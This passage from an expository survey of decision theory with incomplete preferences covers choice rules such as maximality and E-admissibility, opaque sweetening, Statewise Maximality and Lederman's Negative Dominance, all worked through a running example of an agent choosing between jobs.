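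On a different reading, continuity is a mathematical convenience with no content of its own. Khan and Uyanık quote, admittedly out of context, the decision theorist Peter Wakker's remark that such topological assumptions "cannot be verified or falsified by observations". This is true of each of the two axioms on its own. If we find that the agent prefers (7, 2) to M and has a gap after we mix in a 1% chance of L, the preference might still survive a 0.1% chance, and no finite number of observations can exclude every smaller chance. For a similar reason, no finite number of observations can falsify mixture continuity.

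Together, however, the axioms do have consequences for behaviour. If an agent with transitive preferences strictly prefers one option to another and leaves some pair of options unranked, at least one of the axioms is false of that agent, although this doesn't show which. Uyanik and Khan (2022), in *The Continuity Postulate in Economic Theory*, note that "continuous" has several meanings in economics. It can describe the whole set of ranked pairs, the options better or worse than a given one, or only what happens as a mixing probability changes. Calling continuity a technical assumption doesn't settle which meaning a theory needs.

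Aumann thought the two axioms equally plausible, and McCarthy and Mikkola agree that neither has the advantage in the abstract. They suggest, among other things, developing a theory of each kind and seeing which conclusions depend on the choice. This seems the right way to treat cases like (7, 2) and M, which arise only because the job agent's range of weights stops at exactly 0.3. If a real person's range has vague limits, there may be no exact probability at which her preference ends and she has none, and so nothing for either axiom to describe correctly. Her lack of preference between L and T doesn't depend on where the limits are. Using the theorems to argue that she must prefer one or the other, or be indifferent, relies on a claim about the edge of the range, which is much less certain than her lack of preference in this case.

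## Choosing from a menu: maximal, optimal and other admissible options

The job agent has to take some job, even though it can't rank L against T. *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (Sen 1997) calls this "decisional inescapability". A person may have to choose even if she hasn't finished judging her options. A theory of incomplete preferences therefore needs a choice rule, which specifies the options on a menu that the agent may choose, called the admissible options.

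### Maximal and optimal options

Sen distinguishes two standards that coincide when preferences are complete. An option is optimal if the agent weakly prefers it to everything else on the menu. It is maximal if the agent strictly prefers nothing else on the menu to it. If the menu contains only L and T, neither job is optimal, because the agent doesn't weakly prefer either to the other, but both are maximal, because the agent doesn't strictly prefer either to the other.

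In the story of Buridan's ass, a donkey starves between two haystacks because it has no reason to choose one over the other. If the donkey can't rank the haystacks and will accept only an optimal option, it has nothing to choose. But both haystacks are maximal, and starving is not, because the donkey prefers either haystack to starving.

Every optimal option is maximal, since x ≿ y rules out y ≻ x. The converse holds on any menu that has an optimal option. Suppose o is optimal and m is maximal. Then o ≿ m, and because m is maximal, the agent doesn't strictly prefer o to m, so m ≿ o as well. By transitivity, the agent weakly prefers m to everything on the menu, so m is also optimal.

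A finite menu always has a maximal option. To find one, we can start with any option and keep moving to another that the agent strictly prefers to the current one, as long as the menu contains one. Strict preference is transitive and no option is strictly preferred to itself, so we never return to an option we have left. Since the menu is finite, we eventually reach a maximal option.

A menu may have no maximal option if it is infinite or if the agent's preferences are cyclic. For example, if an agent who prefers more money can take any sum below €100, a larger sum is always available, so no sum is maximal. And if an agent prefers one job to another whenever the first is better on at least two of pay, meaning and location, its preferences can form a cycle, so that for each job there is another it prefers.

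### Shrinking and enlarging the menu

Economists often test choice rules by checking whether choices from different menus are consistent. Sen's property alpha requires that if an option x is admissible on a menu, it stays admissible when we remove other options. Maximal choice satisfies alpha, because if the agent prefers nothing on the larger menu to x, it prefers nothing on the smaller menu to x either.

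Sen's property beta requires that if x and y are both admissible on a menu, adding options leaves either both admissible or neither. Maximal choice violates this property. L and T are both maximal when they are the only two jobs. If we add L⁺, the law job with half a point more pay, L is no longer maximal because the agent prefers L⁺ to it. T is still maximal because the agent has a preferential gap between T and L⁺.

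An agent with complete preferences satisfies beta because it must be indifferent between any two admissible options, so whatever it prefers to one it also prefers to the other. If a rule admits at least one option from every finite menu and satisfies both alpha and beta, it always admits the best options according to some complete and transitive ranking. In this ranking, x is at least as good as y when x is admissible on the menu {x, y}. If x is at least as good as y, and y is admissible on a larger menu that contains x, then by alpha y is also admissible on {x, y}. Both options are then admissible on {x, y}, so by beta x must be admissible on the larger menu too.

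A choice rule that preserves a gap after a sweetening must therefore violate at least one of the two properties. Violating beta is easy to defend. L and T were both admissible because neither was preferred to the other, not because they were equally good, so an added option that rules out one need not rule out the other.

Alpha is harder to give up, but it can be questioned. A polite guest might take an apple from a full bowl and leave the last one, which seems to violate alpha. Sen gives another reason to study the act of choosing, "process significance", meaning that people can care about how a choice is made and who makes it. The guest's behaviour has nothing to do with incomplete preferences, though. Taking the last apple is arguably a different option from taking one of many, and if we describe it that way, the guest doesn't violate alpha.

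### The job that is never best

Maximal choice is permissive. On the menu of L, T and the plain job M, which we used to test Aumann utilities, all three jobs are maximal. But no weight makes M the best job, because at every weight at least one of L and T is worth 4 or more, while M is worth only 3.5.

The statistician Peter Walley used the name maximality for the rule that admits every maximal option. The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a stricter rule, E-admissibility (E for "expectation"). It admits only options that are best on the menu according to at least one prior in the agent's set or, for the job agent, at least one weight. E-admissibility excludes M, which maximality admits.

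Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2003), in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, compare the rules on a menu with the same structure: a bet that pays 1 if an event happens, a bet that pays 1 if it doesn't, and a sure 0.4. The agent's probabilities for the event range from 0.25 to 0.75. Maximality admits all three options, but E-admissibility excludes the sure 0.4, because at every probability in that range at least one of the bets has an expected value of 0.5 or more. They point out that Savage (1954) had already rejected the middle option in a similar example about group decisions.

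The argument against M is that, at every weight, another option is better by at least half a point. Uncertainty about the weight doesn't justify choosing M, because averaging over the possible weights in any proportions gives another weight between 0.3 and 0.7, and M isn't best there either. This differs from many other decisions, where the best choice under uncertainty would never be best if we knew all the facts. For example, it can be best to insure a house for part of its value, though it would be better to buy no insurance if the house won't burn down and more if it will.

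The argument for M is that no critic can name a job the agent should have taken instead. If the critic names L, the agent can reply that M is better than L at w = 0.3, and if the critic names T, that M is better than T at w = 0.7. The critic can only say that the agent should have taken one or the other. M is therefore acceptable to someone who thinks a choice is wrong only when the chooser prefers a particular alternative.

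E-admissibility satisfies alpha, because an option that is best at some weight is still best at that weight when there are fewer competitors. The earlier example shows that it violates beta. An option that is maximal on each of two menus is also maximal on the combined menu, because anything the agent prefers to it would have been on one of them. E-admissibility doesn't have this property. It admits M when the only alternative is L (M is ahead at w = 0.3) and when the only alternative is T (M is ahead at w = 0.7), but not when both are available.

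Schervish and colleagues, like Bewley, count one option as strictly preferred to another only if it has higher expected utility under every prior. Every E-admissible option is then maximal. This doesn't quite hold for the job agent, which prefers the plain (4.8, 4.8) job to T although the two tie at w = 0.3. For such an agent, we can combine the two rules by admitting only options that are both maximal and best at some weight.

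### What pairs of options leave out

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2010), in *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty*, defend a generalization of E-admissibility. They call a choice rule coherent if there is a set of probability–utility pairs, not necessarily convex, such that the admissible options on any menu are exactly those that are best according to at least one pair in the set. They argue that a coherent rule can't be reduced to pairwise comparisons of options, and that such comparisons lose information about what the agent believes.

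In the earlier example, the job agent and the household of two people with weights 0.3 and 0.7 have the same preferences, but a plain job that competes with L and T can be best at some weight for the job agent and at none for the household. If the plain job scores (4, 4), all three jobs are worth 4 at w = 0.5, and either L or T is worth more at any other weight. The plain job is therefore admissible if and only if 0.5 is in the set of weights.

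The same design can test for any weight. For 0.4, the menu is (7, 2), (1, 6) and (4, 4), which all tie at that weight and no other. Seidenfeld and colleagues prove a general version for probabilities over finitely many states. For every probability distribution, they construct a finite menu whose options are all admissible if and only if the distribution is in the agent's set. Any two different sets of probabilities therefore lead to different admissible choices on some menu.

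They illustrate the value of this information with two medical experts. The first thinks a patient has a 40% chance of being allergic and sunshine has a 20% chance. The second puts these chances at 60% and 80%. Both think the allergy and the weather are independent. Treatment 1 is worth 1 if the patient isn't allergic and 0 otherwise, and treatment 2 is the reverse. The remaining option is to give up 0.01 of value to find out the weather, then give treatment 2 if it is sunny and treatment 1 if it is cloudy.

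| Option | First expert | Second expert | Average of their probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Treatment decided by the weather | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

If the set contains only the two experts' opinions, the weather option is not E-admissible. If we add averages to make the set convex, the option becomes E-admissible, because in the averaged distribution the patient is more likely to be allergic when it is sunny, which neither expert believes. Maximality admits the option in both cases, since neither treatment is better than it according to both experts. *On a notion of independence proposed by Teddy Seidenfeld* finds that judgments of irrelevance like the experts' have very strong consequences, which might be used to argue for E-admissibility.

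The experts' disagreement about the weather is a good reason to exclude the weather option, even though that option may still look like a fair compromise. Both experts value it above a coin toss between the treatments, which would be worth only 0.50 to each of them. But they do so only because the first expects clouds, and therefore treatment 1, while the second expects sunshine, and therefore treatment 2, and they can't both be right.

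The household's case is different. Suppose it can choose L, T or a plain job worth 4.2 to each member. A coin toss between L and T is worth only 4 to each. The plain job's advantage over the toss doesn't come from a disagreement about facts, yet the rule excludes the plain job because it is neither member's favourite. The case for keeping a set of opinions non-convex is therefore better when the opinions are about facts than when they are about values.

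Whether pairwise comparisons leave out anything important also depends on what a weight represents. If each weight gives a ranking that a person could permissibly adopt, each person would choose the best job by her own weight, and the E-admissible jobs are exactly the ones these people would choose. If the agent instead has divided motives, the range only summarizes the trades it would make. The job agent and an agent with the weights 0.3 and 0.7 would then be the same agent described in two ways, and it would be strange if the description affected what the agent may choose.

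### Adding lotteries to the menu

Maximality and E-admissibility both reject M if the menu also includes an even lottery between L and T. The agent prefers this lottery to M because the lottery is worth 4 at every weight. Any lottery that gives L with a probability between about 0.19 and 0.81, and T otherwise, is also better than M at every weight.

To see why the agreement is general, we can plot each option by its value at w = 0.3 on the horizontal axis and its value at w = 0.7 on the vertical axis. L is at (3.2, 4.8), T at (4.8, 3.2) and M at (3.5, 3.5). For the cautious agent, which needs an advantage at every weight, an option is maximal if nothing on the menu lies both above it and to its right. M passes this test, but it lies below the straight line from L to T, which becomes part of the menu when we add every lottery between the options.

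Now suppose that a menu contains every lottery between its options, and that x is maximal. The menu is a convex set, and so is the region above and to the right of x. They don't overlap, because x is maximal, so we can draw a straight line through x that separates them. The line can't slope upwards, because it would then cut through the region. Every other slope, including horizontal and vertical, corresponds to a weight from 0.3 to 0.7, and at that weight nothing on the menu is worth more than x. So x is E-admissible.

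Schervish and colleagues attribute the general result to Walley, who proved it for convex menus and closed, convex sets of priors. They extend it to open sets of priors when the menu consists of finitely many options and the lotteries between them. If the set of priors is neither open nor closed, the rules can disagree even on a convex menu. In their three-state example, the options are a sure 0.2, a bet that pays 1 in the first state, and an act that pays −1.8, 1.2 and 0.2. All three are worth 0.2 at the prior (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), which lies on the boundary of the set but isn't in it. At every prior in the set, one of the first two options is better than the third, but no mixture of them is better at all of these priors. The third option is therefore maximal without being best at any prior, and adding the missing prior would make it E-admissible. So pairwise comparison can lose information even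 about convex sets of priors. This loss matters only if we know exactly which boundary points belong to the agent's set, and ordinary beliefs are unlikely to be so precise.

Evren's result, discussed above with Aumann utilities, is the counterpart for lotteries. Evren calls the method scalarization because it maximizes one utility at a time instead of comparing many. It finds every maximal lottery in a convex menu if the set of utility functions is compact and convex and the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when every function rates the first higher.

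The method is less reliable for preferences like the job agent's. Maximizing the function at an endpoint weight can select an option that isn't maximal, such as T when the plain (4.8, 4.8) job is available. If we leave out the endpoint weights to avoid this, we can miss maximal options. For example, if the options fill a disc in the plot, the point furthest to the right is maximal, but only the endpoint weight w = 0.3 selects it.

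Such preferences can also make maximal choice sensitive to tiny changes in the menu. Gorno and Rivello (2020), in *A Maximum Theorem for Incomplete Preferences*, describe a consumer, Ann, with two utility functions. One values two goods equally, and the other values the second good twice as much as the first. Ann has 1 to spend, the first good costs 1, and the second costs slightly more. Buying one unit of the first good is then maximal, because it gives her more utility under the first function than anything else she can afford. It stays maximal as the price of the second good falls towards 1. At a price of exactly 1 it is no longer maximal, because Ann strictly prefers a unit of the second good, which gives her the same utility under the first function and more under the other. Evren shows that this can't happen if strict preferences between lotteries survive small changes to both lotteries.

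Evren's result also supports using E-admissibility when the menu contains no lotteries. Under the same conditions, an option is best by some utility function exactly when it would still be maximal if every lottery over the options were added to the menu. In his example, an academic called Klaus has to book a restaurant for himself and a guest whose tastes he doesn't know. One restaurant is good for vegetarian food, another is good for meat, and the third serves both but does neither as well. Klaus can't rank any two of them, but he prefers choosing at random between the two specialists to booking the third. Evren credits Yuval Heller with the proposal that it is rational to choose an option only if it would still be maximal with the lotteries added.

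Klaus can toss a coin without the restaurants' cooperation, and someone choosing between jobs can toss one at home. But she then has to act on the result. If the coin selects T, she still has to choose between T and M, and she has no preference between them. If she would switch to M at that point, she wasn't really able to choose the lottery.

Seidenfeld and colleagues go further and adopt an axiom that excludes M. Under this axiom, if an option is inadmissible when every lottery between the options is available, it is also inadmissible when none is. Maximality violates the axiom. A defender of maximality can reply that the axiom requires an agent who can't randomize to reject M because of an option the agent doesn't have. The axiom is convincing for people like Klaus, but it is harder to see why it should apply to someone who has no coin or couldn't stick to the result of a toss.

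### Interval dominance, worst-case choice and minimax regret

Interval dominance is more permissive than maximality. It excludes an option only if the option's highest value is lower than some other option's lowest value. L and T both range from 3.2 to 4.8, and M is always worth 3.5, so the rule admits all three. It even admits L alongside L⁺, which is better than L at every weight, because L⁺ ranges from 3.35 to 5.15 and the two ranges overlap. This mistake arises because the rule uses only the two ends of each range, without regard to which weights produce them. It is useful mainly as a quick first test, since any option it excludes is also not maximal.

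Worst-case choice admits the options with the highest minimum value, as when Gilboa and colleagues complete an agent's preferences with the worst prior. We saw that this puts M ahead of L and T, so the rule selects the one job that E-admissibility excludes. Because it uses a complete ranking, it satisfies alpha and beta, but it also treats L and T as equally good. If we add L⁺ to the menu of L and T, the rule selects L⁺ alone, so the half-point raise decides between L⁺ and T even though the agent's preferences still don't rank them.

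Levi first applied E-admissibility, then applied other criteria, including one for security, to the options that passed. If the security criterion selects the option with the highest minimum value, the combined rule violates alpha. When the menu is L⁺, T and M, M is not E-admissible and L⁺ has a higher minimum than T, so the agent chooses L⁺. When the menu is only L⁺ and M, both are E-admissible and M has the higher minimum, so the agent chooses M.

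Minimax regret selects the option whose largest regret is smallest, where an option's regret at a weight is the amount by which it falls short of the best option at that weight. At w = 0.3, T is best at 4.8, and the regret is 1.6 for L and 1.3 for M. At w = 0.7, L is best, and the regret is 1.6 for T and 1.3 for M. The largest regrets occur at these two endpoints, so the rule selects M, whose largest regret is 1.3.

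This rule also breaks alpha. If the menu contains only L and M, the largest regret is 0.3 for L and 1.3 for M, so the rule selects L. For the same reason, it selects T from a menu of T and M. The rule therefore rejects M when only one of the other jobs is available but selects it when both are, which is the opposite of what happens under E-admissibility. This is because M limits the agent's regret at both ends of the range, which is an advantage only if there is something to regret at both ends.

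The table gives the admissible options on three menus.

| Rule | L, T, M | L, L⁺, T | L, T, M and the even lottery of L and T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimality | none | none | none |
| Interval dominance | L, T, M | L, L⁺, T | L, T, lottery |
| Maximality | L, T, M | L⁺, T | L, T, lottery |
| E-admissibility | L, T | L⁺, T | L, T, lottery |
| Worst-case choice | M | L⁺ | lottery |
| Minimax regret | M | L⁺ | lottery |

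Maximality, E-admissibility and worst-case choice all protect an agent from sure loss if it accepts a bet only when accepting is the only admissible choice, which is the case Schervish and colleagues consider. We therefore can't use sure loss to choose between the three rules. Suppose a finite collection of bets accepted in this way lost money in every state. Under any prior, the collection would have a negative expected value, so at least one of its bets would too. None of the three rules would make accepting that bet the only admissible choice. An agent that accepts bets that are merely admissible lacks this protection, and an agent with gaps in its preferences needs something like Bewley's inertia or a single Aumann utility to avoid losses over a series of exchanges.

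When the lottery is available, every rule in the table excludes M. Each rule takes the lottery's value at each weight to be the average of the values of L and T, so the agent prefers the lottery to M even though it prefers neither L nor T to M.

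## Choosing between gambles whose outcomes cannot be ranked

The job agent compares gambles weight by weight, as it compares jobs. It can therefore prefer one gamble to another even though it is certain not to prefer the job it gets to the job the other gamble would have delivered. Much of the debate about whether a rational agent must have such preferences starts from a 2010 example by the philosopher Caspar Hare.

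### Opaque sweetening

Suppose a fair coin decides which job the agent gets. L⁺ and T⁺ are the law and teaching jobs with half a point more pay.

| Gamble | Heads | Tails | Value at w = 0.3 | Value at w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | L | T | 4 | 4 |
| Sweetened | T⁺ | L⁺ | 4.15 | 4.35 |

If the coin lands heads, the original gamble gives L and the sweetened gamble gives T⁺. If it lands tails, the original gives T and the sweetened gamble gives L⁺. The agent can't rank the two jobs in either pair, so however the coin lands, it won't prefer the job from the sweetened gamble. But the sweetened gamble offers the same chances of the same jobs with more pay, and it has a higher expected value at every weight. Hare called this kind of case opaque sweetening.

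Hare gave arguments on both sides and concluded that the agent should take the sweetened gamble. One of his arguments, as Lederman presents it, uses the sweetened gamble's mirror image, which gives L⁺ on heads and T⁺ on tails. The agent should prefer the mirror image to the original gamble, because it gives a better job whichever way the coin lands. The agent should also be indifferent between the mirror image and the sweetened gamble, because they differ only in which side of the coin goes with which job, and the agent has no reason to care about that. By transitivity, the agent should prefer the sweetened gamble to the original.

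Stochastic Dominance gives the same verdict. In Francis and Gustafsson's version, an agent must prefer gamble G to gamble G′ if

1. for every possible outcome X of either gamble, G is at least as likely as G′ to give something weakly preferred to X, and
2. for some possible outcome Y, G is more likely than G′ to give something weakly preferred to Y.

Under stochastic dominance, only the chances of the outcomes matter, not the states in which they occur. Someone who likes money should prefer a gamble that pays $4 on heads and $2 on tails to one that pays $1 on heads and $3 on tails, even though the first gamble pays less on tails. Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, point out that the principle allows very different attitudes to risk. Expected utility theory satisfies it, and so do several theories that permit more risk aversion.

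When preferences are incomplete, this definition needs a repair, which Lederman takes from Jeffrey Russell. Consider an agent that weakly prefers one job to another exactly when the first scores at least as high on both pay and meaning. One lottery gives a (2, 2) job with probability 0.7 and a (0, 0) job otherwise. Another gives a (2, 0), a (0, 2) or a (2, 2) job with equal probability. The chance of a job at least as good as (2, 0) is 0.7 in the first lottery and ⅔ in the second. The chances are the same for (0, 2), and for (2, 2) they are 0.7 and ⅓. By the definition above, the agent must prefer the first lottery, although it carries a 0.3 chance of a job worse than any the second can give.

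The repaired version requires that we can divide the two lotteries into pieces of equal probability and pair the pieces so that the agent weakly prefers the dominant lottery's piece in every pair and strictly prefers it in at least one. The sweetened gamble meets this requirement because we can pair L⁺ with L and T⁺ with T.

### The case for a permission to refuse

According to Statewise Maximality, you may lack a preference for a gamble if there is no state of the world in which you would prefer its outcome to the other gamble's, so the job agent may turn down the sweetened gamble. Miriam Schoenfield defended a version of this principle in 2014, as did Adam Bales, Daniel Cohen and Toby Handfield. Ryan Doody accepts a related principle, which permits you to choose a gamble if you would prefer its outcome in some state and disprefer it in none.

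The main argument for Statewise Maximality appeals to what the agent would prefer with full information. The agent knows that however the coin lands, it won't prefer the sweetened gamble's outcome once it sees the result, so it is hard to see why it must prefer the sweetened gamble now. Schoenfield added that a requirement to take the sweetened gamble would force us to make choices that we are certain will bring no improvement in value. She thought that anyone who accepts the requirement must have an "expected-value fetish". Ralf Bader replied that the requirement follows from Stochastic Dominance alone, so we can accept it without caring about expected value.

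Hare also developed deferentialism, a theory that permits the original gamble, though he ultimately rejected it. It lets the job agent apply different weights in different states, rather than the usual single weight, and choose any gamble that comes out best on some assignment of weights to states. With a weight of 0.7 on pay if the coin lands heads and 0.3 if it lands tails, the original gamble is worth 4.8 and the sweetened one 3.45.

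Lederman shows that this freedom has strange effects when only one thing is at stake. Suppose the agent has a (4, 4) job, and someone offers it a coin toss that would add 2 points of pay on heads and remove 1 on tails. The toss doesn't affect meaning, the agent values pay linearly, and its average gain would be half a point. But a deferentialist may refuse, because if pay has a weight of 0.3 on heads and 0.7 on tails, the gain is worth 0.6 and the loss 0.7. If the agent admitted every weight strictly between 0 and 1, it could refuse a toss that would add 100 points on heads and remove 1 on tails.

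Statewise Maximality causes similar trouble without the rest of the theory. In the following table, one gamble varies only in pay and the other only in meaning:

| Gamble | Heads | Tails | Average scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay at stake | (2, 4) | (6, 4) | (4, 4) |
| Meaning at stake | (4, 2.5) | (4, 6) | (4, 4.25) |

A risk-neutral agent that values each good linearly should treat each gamble as equal to its average outcome, so it should prefer the gamble with meaning at stake. But the job agent can't rank the two outcomes on heads or the two on tails, so Statewise Maximality allows it not to have this preference. Lederman considers this a powerful new argument against Statewise Maximality, because the principle conflicts with the standard treatment of gambles that require no trade-offs.

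### Three replies to Statewise Maximality

Francis and Gustafsson attack the inference that if you wouldn't prefer a gamble with full information, you needn't prefer it now. One defence of this inference is that you may always defer to a better-informed version of yourself with the same tastes. But suppose one gamble gives L⁺ if a fair coin lands heads and L if it lands tails, and another gives L on heads and L⁺ on tails. You should be indifferent between them now, even though you know that your informed self won't be. So you can't always defer to your informed self.

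It doesn't help to say that you may defer only about relations that settle what to choose. Suppose you can bet on either side of a fair coin, and each bet costs 6 and pays 10 if it wins. Your informed self will prefer one of the two bets to not betting, but you should still not bet. Francis and Gustafsson conclude that the defence fails unless someone explains why we may defer about a lack of preference in particular. A defender could adopt the rule that we may defer only about a lack of preference, which their cases don't refute. But without an explanation, that rule is little more than a restatement of Statewise Maximality, so it can't support the principle.

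Another defence starts from the thought that decision theory should help us get outcomes we prefer. On this view, a state should count for a gamble if we prefer its outcome there, and a state should count for neither side if we have no preference. Francis and Gustafsson point out that this supports a stricter principle, on which you must prefer a gamble if you would prefer its outcome in some state and disprefer it in none. The stricter principle produces cycles. Take three equally likely states:

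| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | L⁺ | T | L |
| B | L | L⁺ | T |
| C | T | L | L⁺ |

A gives a better job than B in state 1, and the agent can't rank the jobs they give in the other states, so it must prefer A to B. Likewise, it must prefer B to C because of state 2, and C to A because of state 3. But all three gambles give the same chances of the same jobs.

The cycle refutes only the stricter principle, which Doody rejects while keeping the permission to choose such gambles. Francis and Gustafsson answer that his reasons for the permission are equally reasons for a preference. They propose that a gamble can be favoured only for respects in which its outcomes are preferable. By that standard, the sweetened gamble is favoured, because it averages 4.5 on pay to the original's 4 and both average 4 on meaning.

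Their direct argument uses transitivity and the Sure-Thing Principle. This principle says that if two gambles have the same outcome in some states, you should rank them as you would on the supposition that none of those states occurs. They call you coin-flip indifferent between X and Y if you don't mind which of two equally likely states gives X and which gives Y. They first show that this relation is transitive. Suppose you are coin-flip indifferent between X and Y, and between Y and Z, and consider four gambles over equally likely states:

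| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | Z | Y |
| 2 | Y | Z | X |
| 3 | Z | Y | X |
| 4 | Z | X | Y |

In states 1, 2 and 3 respectively, gamble 1 gives X, Z and Y; gamble 2 gives Y, Z and X; gamble 3 gives Z, Y and X; and gamble 4 gives Z, X and Y. Gambles 1 and 2 differ only by a swap of X and Y, gambles 2 and 3 only by a swap of Y and Z, and gambles 3 and 4 only by a swap of X and Y. You are coin-flip indifferent between X and Y and between Y and Z, so you are indifferent between each gamble and the next. By transitivity, you are indifferent between gambles 1 and 4. Both give Y in state 3, so by the Sure-Thing Principle you are coin-flip indifferent between X and Z.

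The remaining premise is that you are coin-flip indifferent between two outcomes whenever one is at least as good as the other in every respect you care about. The (0, 0) job W is worse than both L and T in every respect, so the job agent is coin-flip indifferent between L and W and between W and T, and hence between L and T. The agent is therefore indifferent between the original gamble and its mirror image, which gives T on heads and L on tails. The sweetened gamble gives a better job than this mirror image in both states, so the agent must prefer the sweetened gamble to the original.

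Francis and Gustafsson anticipate the objection that the premise about W assumes most of what they want to prove. They reply that opaque sweetening casts doubt on reasoning from chances only where outcomes can't be ranked, and the premise is about outcomes that can be. A deferentialist can still reject the premise. With a weight of 0.3 on heads and 0.7 on tails, a toss that gives L⁺ on heads and W on tails is worth 1.675, and one that gives W on heads and L on tails is worth 2.4. A deferentialist may therefore take the chance of the lower-paid law job, even though the agent can rank L⁺, L and W. This seems worse than preferring a gamble whose outcome the agent will never prefer, so the case for taking the sweetened gamble is stronger.

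### Negative Dominance

Someone who takes the sweetened gamble can still be uneasy about the job agent's preference for the even lottery of L and T over the plain job M, since the agent prefers neither L nor T to M. Hare's argument doesn't help, because it relies on swapping the outcomes for heads and tails, and M gives the same job either way.

Lederman's principle of Negative Dominance forbids this preference. Under this principle, one gamble is preferred to another only if some outcome of the first is preferred to some outcome of the second. Unlike Statewise Maximality, it allows comparisons across states. Preferring the sweetened gamble satisfies it because L⁺ is preferred to L, though they occur on different sides of the coin. Negative Dominance is therefore compatible with Stochastic Dominance.

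If preferences are complete, Negative Dominance reduces to an uncontroversial principle: if the worst outcome of one gamble is at least as good as the best outcome of another, the first gamble is at least as good. Lederman thinks Negative Dominance is no less plausible when preferences are incomplete. Someone who doesn't care about gambling as such can hardly prefer one gamble to another without preferring some prize of the first to some prize of the second. Suppose an agent has no preference between any two of L, T and M, but prefers tossing a coin for L or T to getting M. Lederman calls such a preference "baseless, and bizarre".

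An agent that follows Levi's E-admissibility rule looks less bizarre, because it has already rejected M from the menu of three. Lederman considers a version of this answer, but finds it implausible that M should be allowed against L alone and against T alone but not when both are available.

The earlier Vagueness Sure Thing axiom, from Manzini and Mariotti's *On the Representation of Incomplete Preferences over Risky Alternatives* (2008), is stronger than Negative Dominance. Under this axiom, if f₁ and g₁ are in a gap, and f₂ and g₂ are in a gap, then a mixture of f₁ and f₂ is in a gap with the mixture of g₁ and g₂ in the same proportion. It applies if there is even one way to pair the outcomes into gaps, whereas Negative Dominance applies only if no outcome of the first gamble is preferred to any outcome of the second. We can pair L with T⁺ and T with L⁺, so the axiom implies a gap between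 the original and sweetened gambles, which conflicts with Stochastic Dominance. Manzini and Mariotti noticed this conflict two years before Hare's paper.

Their theorem represents preferences by intervals of utility rather than single numbers, which rules out opaque sweetening. Suppose the agent prefers one job to another exactly when the first job's interval lies wholly above the second's. Suppose also that it prefers L⁺ to L and T⁺ to T. If the top of T's interval is at least as high as the top of L's, then T⁺ lies above L as well as T, so the agent prefers T⁺ to L. If L's top is higher, it prefers L⁺ to T by the same reasoning. So the axiom suits agents whose preference gaps come from imprecision on a single scale, but not agents like the job agent, whose gaps come from trading off two goods.

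### The conflict with independence

Lederman proves that Negative Dominance is incompatible with independence for agents much like the job agent. The proof also assumes that when only one good varies, the agent values a lottery at its average, as a risk-neutral agent who values the good linearly would. In one example, the choice is between a sure (4, 4) job and an even lottery over an (8, 2) job and a (2, 8) job. The job agent can't rank either the (8, 2) job or the (2, 8) job against the (4, 4) job, because each is worth 3.8 at one end of the range of weights and 6.2 at the other, while the (4, 4) job is always worth 4.

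1. An even lottery of (8, 4) and (0, 4) varies only in pay, so the agent is indifferent between it and (4, 4). It is also indifferent between (4, 4) and an even lottery of (4, 8) and (4, 0), which varies only in meaning.
2. By independence, the agent is indifferent between (4, 4) and a lottery that gives each of (8, 4), (0, 4), (4, 8) and (4, 0) with probability ¼.
3. We now improve (0, 4) to (0, 8) and (4, 0) to (8, 0). The agent prefers the improved lottery to the previous one, and so to (4, 4).
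4. The improved lottery contains (4, 8) and (0, 8), which differ only in pay. An even lottery of these two is as good as (2, 8). It also contains (8, 4) and (8, 0), which differ only in meaning, and an even lottery of these is as good as (8, 2).
5. By independence, the improved lottery is as good as an even lottery of (8, 2) and (2, 8). The agent therefore prefers this even lottery to (4, 4), although it prefers neither (8, 2) nor (2, 8) to (4, 4).

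No step of the proof averages a lottery over jobs that differ in both pay and meaning. The proof doesn't depend on the exact range of weights, and Lederman shows that a version of it also covers agents that are averse to risk or value additional pay less as their pay rises. For these agents, it is enough that every lottery in which one good varies is as good as some sure amount of that good, and that every intermediate amount is as good as some lottery between a higher and a lower amount.

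An agent can satisfy both independence and Negative Dominance if it gives up nearly all preferences about risk. Lederman's example is an agent whose utility functions include every function that never falls as pay or meaning rises. One such function gives 1 to any job that scores at least 4 on both and 0 to all others. It ranks (4, 4) above the lottery, so the agent doesn't prefer the lottery. But this agent also has no preference between a sure (1, 4) job and an even chance of (8, 4) or (0, 4), even though the jobs differ only in pay and the gamble's average pay is 4.

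### A theory without independence

We could also keep Negative Dominance and give up independence. Lederman constructs a theory of this kind from two further principles, the repaired version of Stochastic Dominance and Good Expectations. Under Good Expectations, an agent that can rank all the possible outcomes of a lottery against each other values the lottery at its average. An even chance of (8, 8) or (2, 2) is therefore as good as (5, 5). Good Expectations doesn't apply to an even chance of (8, 2) or (2, 8), which has the same average, because the agent can't rank those two outcomes.

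Lederman proves that these principles are consistent with Negative Dominance for an agent that weakly prefers one option to another exactly when the first scores at least as high as the second on both goods. The proof also applies to the job agent if we describe each job by its values at w = 0.3 and w = 0.7 instead of its pay and meaning, because those two values determine the agent's preferences. The theory can then imply Hare's verdict on the sweetened gamble and leave the agent without a preference between M and the lottery of L and T.

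The drawback is that these preferences violate independence in two places. The agent is indifferent between (4, 4) and each of two lotteries, one with only pay at stake and the other with only meaning at stake, but not between (4, 4) and an even chance of the two lotteries. The agent also isn't indifferent between the improved lottery and an even chance of (8, 2) or (2, 8), though each half of one is as good as the corresponding half of the other. Only one of these violations is needed to escape the proof. Lederman leaves open whether a theory can have just one, and has found no utility function, or set of them, that represents the preferences.

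Many theorists already reject independence because of Allais's examples, in which people give up expected winnings for certainty. Lederman's theory also violates independence, but Lederman doesn't think this precedent helps justify the violation. Theorists who permit risk aversion usually also permit risk neutrality, and a risk-neutral agent can satisfy independence. In Lederman's theory, even an agent that is risk-neutral about each good must violate it. Lederman would like to explain why independence fails in this way, but doesn't have an explanation.

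### Adding up by respect or by state

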